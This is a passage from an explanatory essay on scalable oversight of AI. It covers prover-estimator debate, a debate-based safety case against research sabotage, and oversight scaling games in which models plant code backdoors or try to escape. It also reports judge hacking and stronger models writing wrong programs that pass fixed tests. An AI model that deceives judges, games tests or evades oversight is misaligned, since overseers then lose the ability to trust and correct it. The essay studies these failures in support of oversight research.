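One remedy is to write out every step in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates along these lines in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In theory, the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing even if its opponent has exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI system can become impossibly long when expanded into steps that a person can judge. Human experts have a similar difficulty when their confidence comes from years of experience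 and not from an argument they could spell out for a layperson.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the critic estimate probabilities instead of finding the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. At the last level, a person judges a claim simple enough to check. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she was right about whether it was too high or too low.

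Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't locate.

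Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win and that an honest Bob, with computing comparable to hers, can on average hold his own against a dishonest Alice. "Comparable" becomes a generous description as the number of subclaims grows, because their bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims at each level. That factor is about a billion when q is 10.

An honest Alice also needs to know the answers to the subclaims in her argument, and the argument needs to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. If each of the 40 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, however the errors are related. By contrast, if a proof has 40 essential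 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails could be as high as 40%.

The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in medicine or law. It helps little with long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold, the kind of argument that kernels check best. If Alice can find only an unstable argument for a true claim, she will lose. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it would exclude some correct advice.

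The theory was itself proved informally, and the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

Even if everything works, the guarantee holds on average across many questions, while a kernel's guarantee covers each proof it accepts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) takes this into account. It outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing its research won't sabotage that research, and one of the argument's four main claims is that the company can tolerate some errors.

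### As the gap grows

Oversight gets harder as the system becomes more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games in which one model tries to get past another. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for intermediate models that each supervise a slightly stronger one:

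| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They come from simplified games and old models, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between games. Debate did best because stronger judges were more accurate and stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. This result assumes the debaters oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

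Kenton and colleagues saw the same trend in training, where a solver learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, though an extra round of debate offset this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a judge that, late in training, accepted 97% of wrong answers that had been cut off partway.

Tests that involve no judge can weaken too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that incorrect programs written by stronger models are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. Developers can raise the pass mark for a stronger model if the checker gives scores, but if it only passes or fails a program, someone has to write better tests.

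Lean's kernel is far less capable than the models whose proofs it checks, but this isn't a problem because it doesn't have to understand a proof or be persuaded by one.

### Should society insist on certificates?

Tasks differ in how much of this protection they can have:

| What people can check | Example | What success shows | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full certificate | A sorting program with a Lean proof | The program meets its specification for every list | Whether the specification is complete |
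| Part of the result | A new drug that works in two independent trials | It helped the patients in those trials | Rare side effects, and whether other patients would benefit |
| Nothing except the argument | Advice on whether to sign an arms treaty | The readers found no fault they thought decisive | Almost everything |

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI prefer systems whose work comes with certificates, and the evidence on growing gaps supports them. A certificate keeps its value however capable or deceptive its author is, and whoever produces the result does most of the work. Debate and critique are improving, but a judge who is right 58% or even 90% of the time is a poor defense against a system that can try thousands of arguments.

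The objection to accepting only certified advice from superhuman systems is that it would exclude much of what people most want from them. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough or robust enough to verify. A government that refused all uncertified AI advice would still depend on judgment, because it would rely on human advisers, who don't supply certificates either.

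It makes more sense to insist on certificates where they are available and to divide other tasks so that people can check more of each. Advice on a carbon tax, for example, might include a program that calculates each household's bill, a forecast of emissions and a claim that the tax is fair. The program could come with a proof, and people could test the forecasting method on past years. Only the claim about fairness would depend entirely on judgment, and advisers could spend most of their time on it.

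Certifying one part of a piece of advice can make the rest look more reliable than it is. Readers of OpenAI's October papers faced the same problem when the Lean code proved something other than the main theorem. Anyone who presents partly certified advice should mark exactly which claims the certificate covers. When a decision depends on the uncertified claims, a government can sometimes try the policy in one region first, which replaces some of the judgment with a test.
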